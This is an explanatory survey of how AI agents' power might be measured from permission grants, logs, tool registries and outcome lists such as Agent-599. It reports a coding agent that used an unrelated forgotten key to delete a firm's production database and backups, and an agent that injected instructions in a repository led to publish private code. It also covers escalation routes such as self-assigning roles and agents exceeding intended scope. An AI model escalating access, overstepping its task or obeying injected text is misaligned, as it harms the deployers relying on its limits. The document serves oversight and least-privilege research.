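# Observable indicators of AI systems' power in deployment telemetry and permission logs

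## What power means here and what a record can show

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The organisation or person that puts an agent to use (the deployer) keeps a list of what it may do. The agent's software records what it tried to do, and the shops, banks and mail servers it deals with keep their own records. Researchers and AI companies have started to count things in these records, and public bodies are becoming interested too. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked the spread of tools for making financial transactions as part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. Some of these counts seem to indicate how much power AI systems have in practice, but whether they do depends first on what one means by power.

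### Power as a capacity

The working definition is a broad one: power is the capacity to bring about outcomes, including through other people.

Political theorists have argued mostly about the part that runs through other people. The best-known account comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B as far as A can get B to do what B would otherwise not have done. A man on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right has no power over the traffic, although every driver complies, because they would all have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left when it would have gone straight on does have power over it. Dahl turned this contrast into a measure, M, which is a difference between two probabilities:

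M = P(response | A acts) − P(response | A does not act)

His example is a student with a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a teacher's polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, M is zero and the teacher has no power in the matter. If the teacher's threat of a failing grade raises the chance to 99 in 100, M is 0.98.

Dahl confined all this to relations among people, which fits AI agents poorly, because an agent that can delete a company's database can bring about a very large outcome without getting anybody to do anything. An older view covers that case by treating power as an ability to act, a power *to* rather than a power *over*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this view through Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt. Steven Lukes, probably Dahl's most influential critic, rejected it in 1974 on the ground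 that it hides the conflict involved when people exercise power over one another. By 2005 he had changed his mind and described power as a potentiality that may never become actual, which makes power over people one kind of capacity among others. The working definition follows the later Lukes, though some theorists still hold that power-to and power-over are different concepts that shouldn't be merged.

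If power is a capacity, an agent can hold it without exercising it. An agent authorised to spend £5,000 that has so far spent £84 holds much more power than it has exercised, and a list of its purchases would not show the difference. Adding up an agent's permissions, budgets and access measures only what Dahl called the *base* of its power, and he warned that a base is inert until somebody exploits it. A president's veto, for example, belongs to the base, and the threat to use it is a *means*. The responses he can get from Congress make up the *scope* of his power, and M is the amount of that power.

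Peter Morriss called the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, answers that it is no fallacy if the resources are measured relationally, because what money can do depends on how much everyone else has. That seems right. A budget of £5,000 buys plenty of train tickets but has no effect on their price. Permission to approve invoices gives someone more power if only one other person in the firm has it. A total of permissions or pounds doesn't include this comparison, so information about what others hold has to come from elsewhere.

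### One booking, four records

Suppose a firm gives its staff an office assistant, an agent that reads email and books travel. The agent uses a language model, which a separate company, the model provider, runs on its own computers. The application built around the model has a few *tools*, which are functions the agent can call to search the mailbox, read the calendar, look up trains, buy a ticket or send a message. Stein sorts tools by their direct impact into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. The train lookup is a perception tool, and the ticket purchase is an action tool. A *tool call* is one request to use one tool, with its arguments. For example, a call to buy a ticket includes the train, date, passenger and price.

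A *permission* is an authorisation to do something, which is different from a tool. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a web browser tool if the user provides login details, or through a tool for running code if the user supplies the right access token. An agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can reach by all such routes together, may therefore be wider than any list of grants suggests.

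*Telemetry* is the data a running system emits about its own operation, such as how many calls it made and how long each took. A *log* is a stored, time-ordered list of events, and it always matters which system wrote it.

Now an engineer at the firm asks the assistant for a train to Leeds on Thursday.

The first trace of that booking dates from weeks before the request, when an administrator authorised the assistant to read staff mailboxes and calendars and to spend up to £200 a trip on travel. This authorisation is the *grant*. The firm's identity system, which controls which people and programs can access which accounts, recorded the mailbox permission. The travel agency's corporate account holds the spending limit. Neither entry shows whether the assistant has ever used these permissions.

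The assistant finds an 8:15 train for £84. Its application asks the engineer to confirm, unless she has switched on auto-approval, a setting that lets actions go ahead without a person confirming each one. Her click, or the setting that replaced it, is the *decision*, which the application records. A click is weak evidence that anyone read the screen, and a missing click is weak evidence that nobody checked the work, because people may check it somewhere else. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that its own data has this limit, since an agent that appears to run by itself may have human review further downstream, where the provider cannot observe it.

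The application then sends the purchase request, which the model composed. This request is the *action*, and usually at least the application and the model provider have a copy of it. The copy is a record of an attempt, since the train may be full, the card may fail, or the travel site may be a mock-up that a developer built for testing. Such tests complicate any count of tool calls. When Anthropic analysed a random sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' traffic, it could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations.

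The *effect* is what changed in the world, in this case a seat in the rail operator's reservation system and a charge at the card issuer. Both are independent records because the agent controls neither system, so they are the best evidence that anything happened. But the reservation carries the engineer's name and the firm's card, and may well not show that software made it. To find out what the assistant did that week, an auditor has to match the rail operator's entry to the application's log by time and amount, and gaps in either can prevent a match.

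### Reading power from a record

The entries in these records can be used to compute an *indicator* of power, a quantity taken as a sign of something that nobody observes directly. Social scientists call the unobserved thing a construct. An indicator can differ greatly from its construct, and Dahl is unusually frank about how this happens.

Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 United States senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. His measure required comparing what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill with what it did when he stayed out of it. Nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, but the record of the votes was complete, so the researchers used each senator's vote as a stand-in for his earlier efforts. Dahl pointed out a flaw in this method, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator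 who does nothing except guess which way the majority will go and vote with it ranks at the very top, even though the Senate has power over him.

An AI agent can also be a chameleon. If staff accept 98 out of 100 of the assistant's suggestions, it may be steering their travel, or it may have learned to suggest what they would have picked anyway. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases. A log of an agent's activity gives the first probability in Dahl's formula but not the second, which is the probability of the same outcome without the agent. Estimating the second requires a comparison, perhaps with staff who don't have the assistant or with the months before it arrived. The engineer would probably have gone to Leeds regardless, on much the same train, so the assistant's power over that outcome was probably close to nil.

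The political theorist Brian Barry called the part of success that would have come anyway "luck", meaning the chance of getting what you want without trying. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, accept that a single lucky match proves nothing, but argue that chance alone is not a plausible explanation when outcomes match a group's interests year after year. Business owners constrain governments just by carrying on business, without lobbying or threatening anyone. Logs can therefore also miss power, because power of this sort involves no special action to record. If assistants at thousands of firms all choose the cheapest refundable fare, railways have a reason to redesign their fares, even though no agent has sent them a message about it.

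Dahl did not conclude that researchers should give up on measuring power. He thought that with a clear concept they could at least tell that their measures were defective, and in what ways. The candidate measures for AI agents fall into six groups, all of which appear in the Leeds booking.

| Quantity | In the travel booking | Where it mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reading mail and calendars; buying travel up to £200 a trip | Grants |
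| Tools | Mail search, train timetable, ticket purchase, messages | The agent's configuration and its logged actions |
| Freedom to act unasked | Whether the purchase waits for the engineer's click | Decisions |
| Delegated authority | The firm's and the engineer's authority, passed on to the assistant | Grants and decisions |
| Money and compute | £84 on the card; the computing time behind the search | Effects and telemetry |
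| Users and decisions | How many staff rely on the assistant, and how many trips it settles | Actions and effects |

Each has its own units, and whether they add up to one measure is a separate and harder matter.

The table leaves out capability tests because they measure what a model could do if somebody let it. The research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in early 2026 was about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand ran past roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need for the task, not the time the model runs, and its tests have no user interruptions or real-world consequences. Anthropic still takes the figures together as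 a hint that people allow models less latitude than the models could handle. That may well be true, but the gap between five hours and 42 minutes does not measure how much less.

Tests of a model's inclinations are even further from deployment records. *SysAdmin* (2026) is a benchmark that puts a model in the role of an autonomous system administrator, with a rule that it should use no more access than it needs, and measures its propensity to seek power. A model that scores badly can still hold less power in deployment than one that scores well, for example if the first can only read calendars and the second runs a payroll.

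### Which forms of power leave a trail

Money, data and force are different ways of getting results, and records cover some better than others. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power into five modalities: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. It does so to support a strong claim that some AI systems now function as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system meets the paper's test if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass or override it. The office assistant fails because an administrator can revoke its grants in a minute. A fraud-detection system that freezes bank accounts comes closer. The five modalities are a useful checklist even for readers who doubt the larger claim.

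*Economic* power, the ability to allocate or withhold resources, leaves the best record, because each payment has an amount, a date and two parties who both want accurate accounts. *Physical* power, over movement, force and access to places, leaves a fair record wherever a machine takes commands from software, although a logged command doesn't prove that the machine carried it out. One cluster of tool calls in Anthropic's sample concerned moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, but the calls alone could not establish that any container moved.

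*Authoritative* power rests on others accepting an actor's right to command or decide. Grants and approvals record its formal side, but in practice it works through deference, which is much harder to record. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a British welfare system that flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, while front-line staff relied on outputs they could not explain. A log of such a system could list every flag and every official's signature without showing whether any official felt free to disagree.

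The records show only part of an AI system's *epistemic* power, its control over data and information systems. Access logs can list every file an agent opened or changed, but not what people came to take as fact because of it. The records show very little of *narrative* power, the shaping of opinion and behaviour through communication. The provider may hold the text of every conversation, but any resulting change took place in the reader. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues consider these two forms of power the most obvious ones for AI at present, though they argue this from concepts and examples, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, the records are most detailed for the kinds of power that are less obvious in AI systems.

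The hotel booking for the Leeds trip is a small example of this. The assistant goes through forty hotels and shows the engineer three, and she picks the one at the top. Lukes and Haglund observe that shaping options and controlling agendas can come before any open opposition. Here they come before anything that looks like a decision. The engineer approves the booking, and the card statement shows a night in Leeds. The agent's log may keep the list of forty as a search result, but no record shows the cut from forty to three as anyone's decision.

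## Permissions granted, usable and used

Permissions are probably the easiest of the six quantities to count, because somebody usually has to record them before an agent can act on them. But the count is a poor guide to what the agent could do. Most of an agent's permissions may go unused, while one or two let it obtain others that nobody meant to give it.

### What an entry looks like

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading one particular mailbox. A grant is a decision that confers one or more permissions. Records mostly list grants, and one grant can confer many permissions.

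Many online services grant access by *scope*, a named bundle of permissions that a user accepts on a consent screen or selects when creating an access token (a string of characters that works like a password for software). The resulting entry can be a single word, such as `repo`. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant uses a token with that scope to connect to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The scope gives the assistant access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository (one project's code and its history) the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools.

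In a cloud account, where a firm rents computers and storage, an administrator assigns roles. An entry for the office assistant might look like this:

`identity: office-assistant, role: storage-reader, resource: travel-receipts`

A role assignment records only the role's name. A separate policy lists the operations the role allows, so anyone counting permissions needs both records. Editing the policy changes what every holder of the role can do but leaves the assignment unchanged.

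An agent's own configuration lists its tools, for example `tools: search_mail, read_calendar, find_trains, buy_ticket`. Such entries are easy to misread. Coding agents can load *skills*, reusable packages of instructions, and a skill file may contain a line beginning with `allowed-tools`. In Claude Code, this line lets the agent use the listed tools without asking until the user's next message. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the line isn't a limit, though it looks like one, because every other tool stays available.

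Developers also keep settings files for coding agents in the code repository. One entry that Kapner and colleagues discuss is `Bash(python:*)`. Bash is a shell, a program that runs other programs on command, and the entry lets the agent start any Python program without asking for confirmation. It combines permission with approval, because it determines both what the agent may run and whether anyone has to confirm it. Approval settings need separate treatment.

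### Granted, used and effective permissions

Let G be the set of permissions that an agent's grants confer explicitly, and let U be the part of G that the agent exercised in a stated period. The unused share is

1 − |U| / |G|

where the bars stand for the number of items in a set. An action outside G doesn't belong in U. If a log contains one, it deserves its own count, because it means the agent got hold of something that nobody had listed.

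The unused share depends heavily on the period measured. If an assistant files the firm's accounts every April, its filing permission is idle in any 90-day window that misses April. Use also doesn't prove need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents picked a more privileged tool than the task required in over 30% of cases. They also cite a security vendor's finding that identities in cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. That figure isn't about AI agents, but it suggests that a very high unused share is ordinary and doesn't necessarily mean an agent has received special treatment.

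The effective set, E, is everything the agent could do with its grants, including whatever those grants let it obtain. The way to find it is to start with G and keep adding:

E₀ = G

Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ together with every permission that Eₙ allows the agent to obtain

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing new, and the resulting set is E. Suppose the office assistant can read the mailbox of the firm's travel manager. The travel agency sends its password-reset links to that mailbox, so the first round adds the manager's account at the agency. That account can raise spending limits, so the second round adds purchases far above £200. If nothing else follows from those purchases, the third round adds nothing and is the last.

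In a larger example, an agent has 40 grants, each conferring one permission, and used 6 of them in the last 90 days. Its unused share is 1 − 6/40, or 85%. One of the 34 idle grants lets it assign roles in the firm's cloud account, so it can assign itself any role there. With the permissions those roles confer, E is 400. If an administrator removes that grant, and none of the other 39 lets the agent gain more permissions, E falls from 400 to 39, but the unused share only falls from 85% to 84.6%.

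Now suppose the administrator instead removes the other 33 idle grants. Seven remain, of which the agent uses six. The agent can still assign roles and E is still 400, but the unused share drops to about 14%, which would look like an excellent clean-up on a dashboard.

E is the better indicator of capacity, but it is much harder to compute. G is a list that someone can export, whereas computing E requires knowing which permissions lead to which others. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result that it is generally hard to decide whether someone can acquire a given right unless the system's rules are restricted. In real firms, the rules are scattered over dozens of services, and some passwords are stored in places that everyone has forgotten.

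Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* recounts how a coding agent used a forgotten access key to delete the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in April 2026. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials error and found the key, which had nothing to do with its task. The deletion took nine seconds. An administrator who had computed E beforehand would have caught this risk only if they knew the agent could reach the key.

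E can also be too high, because it includes every permission the rules allow the agent to reach, however unlikely the route. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines a similar measure for agents that earn more authority as they show good behaviour. It presents the resulting set as an over-approximation of what can become active, not a forecast of what the agent will bring about. This seems acceptable for a measure of capacity, provided nobody reads 400 as a prediction.

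Parisel adds two routes to power that reviews of a single agent's permissions tend to miss. An agent may be unable to read a payroll file but able to approve someone else's access to it. It may also act through other agents. If the office assistant can write to a calendar that an expenses agent reads before paying claims, the assistant has some influence over payments, even though its own permissions don't list them. Parisel draws such links as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write something the second reads, or when the two can exchange messages. An arrow counts only if the actions involved are far enough apart in the firm's structure, and sensitive enough, to pass a threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

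This probably catches real cases that a list would miss, but the result depends on the threshold the firm chooses. Lowering the threshold can only add arrows to the graph. Parisel says the graph is a cautious screening tool and doesn't show that one agent commands another.

### Why a count of permissions misleads

The count depends first on the unit. The GitHub token from the earlier example has one scope, opens about 40 tools and, if the user has 25 repositories, covers up to 1,000 combinations of tool and repository. All three are correct counts of the same access, so two firms' totals can be compared only if both used the same unit.

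Permissions also differ in consequence, but in a raw count, permission to read a train timetable and permission to delete a repository each add one. One fix is to weight them, and platforms already supply rough categories. Amazon's cloud service sorts actions into listing, reading, tagging, writing and managing permissions, and GitHub ranks its roles from Read up to Admin. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. With these weights, four administrative permissions (36 points) outrank thirty read permissions (30 points), which is an improvement on the raw count. But the ratio of nine to one is arbitrary. Parkinson and colleagues describe the resulting score as a signal set by administrators, not an objective measure of privilege or an estimate of loss.

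Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together, and adding up a weight for each permission misses this. An agent that reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send data outside the firm has a well-known weakness, because a stranger's text may instruct it to send the private data out. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which malicious instructions in a public repository led an agent to use ordinary permissions to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents.

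Their proposed remedy is a multiplier on the price of new access:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the agent's session has already held. If the agent has held one of the three dangerous properties, s is 1.5, and if it has held two, s is 3. A third would make s infinite, and the system refuses the request. A property stays on the session's record even after the agent gives up the permission behind it, because what the agent has read remains in its working memory. The design is only a proposal, and how well it would work is an open question, but it does measure how close a session is to a forbidden combination, which lists of single permissions leave out.

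The most serious problem with counting an agent's tools is that some are general-purpose. An agent with thirty narrow tools can have much less reach than an agent with one shell. A shell is one entry on a tool list, but an agent can use it to delete files, query databases, install software, call other services and do most of what its other tools do. Similarly, a web browser logged in as the user gives the agent access to whatever the user can reach on the web.

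### Counting outcomes instead

One way around this is to stop counting permissions and count the things an agent could bring about. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, a preprint, drew up a list of 599 outcomes that a careful system would protect, which they call Agent-599. It includes deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, reading a credentials file and putting a new version of an application into service. The outcomes fall into seven themes:

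| Theme | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Files and content | 146 |
| Execution environments | 107 |
| Software development and delivery | 99 |
| Host, network and service operations | 83 |
| Applications and business records | 62 |
| Identity and access | 57 |
| Data systems and integrations | 45 |

Each outcome has a written test of completion that doesn't mention any tool. Replacing a credential, for example, counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. A deployment counts only if the running application changes, not just the stored code. This removes the problem with the shell, because deleting a file counts the same whether the agent uses a file tool or a typed command.

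For each outcome, Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about, where a participant may be the agent, the user or an AI reviewer. In their bank example, no group can compensate the client if the case handler has no access to payments. If the handler can pay directly, the smallest group has one member. If the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer has to approve it, the smallest group has two. From these groups they computed the share of the 599 outcomes that a system can reach and the average number of participants needed.

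They applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They read the source code of fixed versions of each product and ran the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data. Eight of the configurations are enough to show the pattern.

| Configuration | Outcomes reachable (of 599) | One participant is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
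|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking the user | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 |

The "Full Access" setting mainly removes the need for a second participant. It adds only two outcomes to those the Codex agent can bring about, but it raises the share the agent can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. The two settings therefore differ greatly in who has to agree, a difference that a measure of reach would almost entirely miss.

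OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the ordinary editing tool but leaves the shell available, and the agent can reach the same 537 outcomes as it can without the mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes drops from 552 to 76. That one tool therefore accounts for 476 outcomes, which is about the best evidence available that a count of tools or permissions can badly misrepresent what an agent can do.

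Chen and colleagues also give each participant a score, averaged over the whole list of outcomes. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if its smallest group has two members and 1/3 if it has three. The Codex agent that has to ask its user scores (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. When it starts helper agents, each helper that inherits its settings also scores 0.764, and the original agent's score doesn't fall. A firm can therefore add holders of a power without reducing the power of existing holders, and the sum of its agents' scores isn't a sensible total. Requiring a reviewing model to agree does lower an agent's score, from 0.916 to 0.468 in Gemini's Yolo mode, which hardly ever asks the user.

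These numbers have several limitations. All 599 outcomes have equal weight, which Chen and colleagues describe as a convention for comparison. A reviewer who approves everything counts the same as a diligent one. The reach figures are lower bounds, because the researchers may have missed routes that would make the true reach larger. The list of outcomes covers what coding agents do, mostly on Linux machines, so it would need rebuilding for an assistant that books train tickets.

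The study's biggest limit for deployed systems is that it gives every configuration the same accounts, credentials and network connections. That is the right choice for comparing products, but a firm's own credentials may matter more than the mode its agent runs in. To get a figure for its own agent, the firm would have to repeat the exercise with the access that agent really has. The method allows this and seems the most promising of the approaches here, though 599 outcomes are a lot of work for one agent.

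### What public repositories contain

Firms rarely publish their agents' permissions, so researchers have studied the settings files in developers' public repositories. Kapner and colleagues collected 9,295 candidate repositories from GitHub topics, mentions in project descriptions, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They removed repositories with no agent components, those with only instruction files, and some sparse or duplicate ones. The remaining 3,171 included 2,660 assembled setups with at least two types of component and 511 collections of skills.

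Broad execution grants, such as `Bash(python:*)`, appeared in 67 of the setups (2.5%). Skill files contained broad advance approval in 101 setups (3.8%). One or both appeared in 165 setups (6.2%). The rates are low partly because many setups have no settings file in which such a grant could appear. Among the 533 setups with settings or hook files (hooks are scripts that run automatically at set moments), 12.6% had broad execution grants.

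Another 260 setups, or 9.8% of the total, start an outside tool server from a software package without naming a version. The program can therefore change with the next installation while its entry in the setup stays the same. This affects how to interpret a permission, although leaving out the version isn't a permission in itself.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined whether configuration files for AI agents declare permissions. The sample was 10,008 repositories drawn from GitHub searches across four bands of popularity. Of these, 846 had any configuration for an AI agent, with 6,145 configuration files in total. Explicit permissions appeared in 31 of the files (0.5%), compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows, which are automated build-and-test scripts.

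Madatha calls the result indicative, which may overstate its strength. His program had to detect declarations in formats that follow no common standard, and with only 31 hits, a few errors would noticeably change the rate. The paper reports 19 raw matches in one place and 37 in another; only 37 is consistent with the 31 he kept and the 6 he discarded. Many agent configuration files are plain-language instructions, which are unlikely to contain a permission list. Madatha also works for a technology company and offers his own software as a remedy for the gap. His finding on maintenance is better supported. Developers had committed 58% of the agent files once and never revised them, though these files were also much newer than the workflows.

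The surveys' results can't be averaged or compared, because one counts broad grants per repository and the other counts any declaration per file. More importantly, neither includes observations of a running agent. A file in a public repository may be a template or a leftover, or a company's policy may override it. Both samples also favour developers who publish their agent tooling, and private firms' practices may be quite different.

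The same line can change meaning between versions of the software. Kapner and colleagues report that a setting called `bypassPermissions`, when placed in a project's own files, stopped having any effect in version 2.1.257 of Claude Code. Their scanner also misread some entries at first. It treated blanket permission for the search program `find` as broad permission to run commands, because `find` can start other programs. Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from the blanket permission, so they withdrew 62 findings. A second program they had written as a check made the same mistake. They conclude that they established what repositories declare but did not measure the consequences at runtime.

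### Access that outlasts the task

A grant has a duration as well as a breadth. *Standing access* is access that continues between tasks. For example, the office assistant holds the ticket-buying permission all year but needs it for perhaps two minutes per trip.

Most evidence on how often AI agents keep access they no longer need comes from companies that sell products to prevent it. Delinea (2026), which makes access-control software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees at organisations with 500 or more staff in eight countries, and published the results at the end of September. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule,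 some leave credentials active until the next audit, and some rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Agents can also start with all the rights their user has built up over the years, which raises separate questions about whose authority they act on.

In the same survey, 87% of IT leaders said that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. According to Clubic, about three quarters of these leaders had confirmed it, so the rest presumably only suspected it. Only 19% said they could detect such access as it happened. The figures come from a vendor's questionnaire, and nobody checked them against access logs. Leaders who can't see what agents do also can't reliably report how often agents exceed their intended scope.

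Another vendor's survey shows how much such answers can differ from practice. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% of the same respondents said they limited agents to the permissions a task requires. The rest relied on broad standing permissions. The 33% figure is probably more accurate because it describes a procedure rather than a feeling, but it is still self-reported. Cequence Security also found that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and it warns that many of these left working credentials behind. Such an agent has an unused share of 100% while its credentials work, and it may no longer appear in any inventory of agents.

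Part of the explanation may be that firms see no other option. In an earlier survey of over 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March (Delinea, 2026), 59% said they lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access for AI agents and other automated accounts.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work and grant more sensitive ones only for the duration of a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and determines a set of permissions for each task when someone assigns it. Firms never did this for people because it was too much trouble, but an agent's task already arrives as text that software can read. Parkinson and colleagues would give an agent a small set of permanent permissions and charge it for each minute it holds any extra access.

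One way to record standing access without asking anyone's opinion is to multiply each permission's weight by the time the agent holds it, add up the results, and compare the total with the same sum for the time the agent needed each permission. A write permission with weight 3 that an agent needs for ten minutes adds 30 weight-minutes. If the agent keeps it for 90 days, it adds 388,800. The share of permissions that go unused doesn't show this difference, because a permission used once in those 90 days counts as used.

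Short-lived permissions would make the other indicators harder to interpret. An agent that gets its access task by task may hold almost no permissions when an auditor exports the list, but could have nearly any permission a few hours later. For such an agent, current grants matter less than the limit its owner has set on what it can be granted. An auditor would need that limit and the log of past grants to say much about the agent's power.

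## The tools agents can call, counted from public registries

An agent's permissions are recorded in its deployer's private files, but many of the tools that agents use are public. Developers publish these tools in a standard format, so anyone can count them without access to private logs.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and most large developers of agents, including OpenAI and Google, support it. To make an application such as a calendar available to agents, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server. Despite its name, the server often runs on the user's own computer. It offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs.

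*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how an agent uses a server. The application around the model requests the server's list of tools and passes their descriptions to the model, which chooses among them. The descriptions therefore have to make sense without the code. Many servers are on GitHub or in online catalogues (registries), where researchers can read the same descriptions as the model.

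Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used data from public registries to study what he calls the *action space* of AI agents, the set of actions they can take in the world. He argues that an agent's tools define its action space, while its autonomy depends on how somebody configured it, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue depends mainly on its model and memory.

A registry lists tools, but not the accounts and keys they need to work. A payment server on GitHub can't move money until someone installs it and connects it to an account. Counts of public tools therefore indicate what people could give to agents, not what any particular agent has.

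### How Stein counted and sorted the tools

The study started with GitHub repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which is a bookmark from another user. It added servers from Smithery, a large registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers without stars, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check that each remaining entry was an MCP server and extract its tools from the README, the introductory page developers write for users. The final dataset had 19,388 servers and 177,436 tools.

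Stein then used a model to sort the tools into perception, reasoning and action. Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but many don't. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no such labels on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample of working servers. Stein's model therefore had to classify tools from their names and descriptions. Human experts who labelled samples without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time.

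The model also separated *narrow-purpose* tools, which work in one constrained environment such as a cryptocurrency wallet, from *general-purpose* tools, which can operate a browser or run any command. It labelled each server once and applied that label to all the server's tools. Agreement with the experts was lower for these labels, at 72%. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the perception, reasoning and action labels.

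To rate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to an occupation. O\*NET surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Occupations scoring above 75 out of 100 count as high-stakes, and those between 50 and 75 as medium-stakes.

The stakes rating is the least reliable part of the method. It depends on matching at the level of detailed tasks, which Stein reports is less reliable, with two different models agreeing less than 70% of the time. A tool also gets the rating of the whole occupation, however minor its own job is. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support lower-stakes subtasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

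Finally, the study needed some measure of use. NPM and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python packages, publish monthly download counts, and Stein could match 3,854 of the servers to them. The counts are per server, so he assumed that one installation meant one use of every tool on it. The share of use that goes to action tools is then

share = Σ dᵢaᵢ / Σ dᵢnᵢ

where, for each server i, d is its downloads, n its number of tools and a its number of action tools.

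The assumption gives servers with many tools a lot of weight. Suppose one server has 20 tools, 15 of them action tools, and gets 100 downloads. Another has one tool, which searches documents, and gets 1,000. Action tools make up 1,500 of the 3,000 assumed uses, or 50%, although only one installation in eleven includes any action tool.

### What the counts show

By this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that control browsers and computers. People download such tools far more than their numbers in the registries would suggest:

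| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, Nov 2024 to Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

A count of published tools alone would have made agents look like mostly readers of data.

Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the published tools, and servers that mainly hosted such tools received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of tools, but servers in this category received only 5% of downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicted.

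The number of servers that can handle payments grew by a factor of about 34, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over the same months, the number of public tools of all kinds grew by a factor of 36, from about 4,888 to 177,000. Payment servers therefore seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall, though the comparison is rough because it sets servers against tools. It is also unclear how many of these servers can move money. The paper's text describes them as able to execute payments, but its chart caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include some that only display invoices. Agents' actual spending is recorded separately.

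According to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its Financial Policy Committee has asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to do further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

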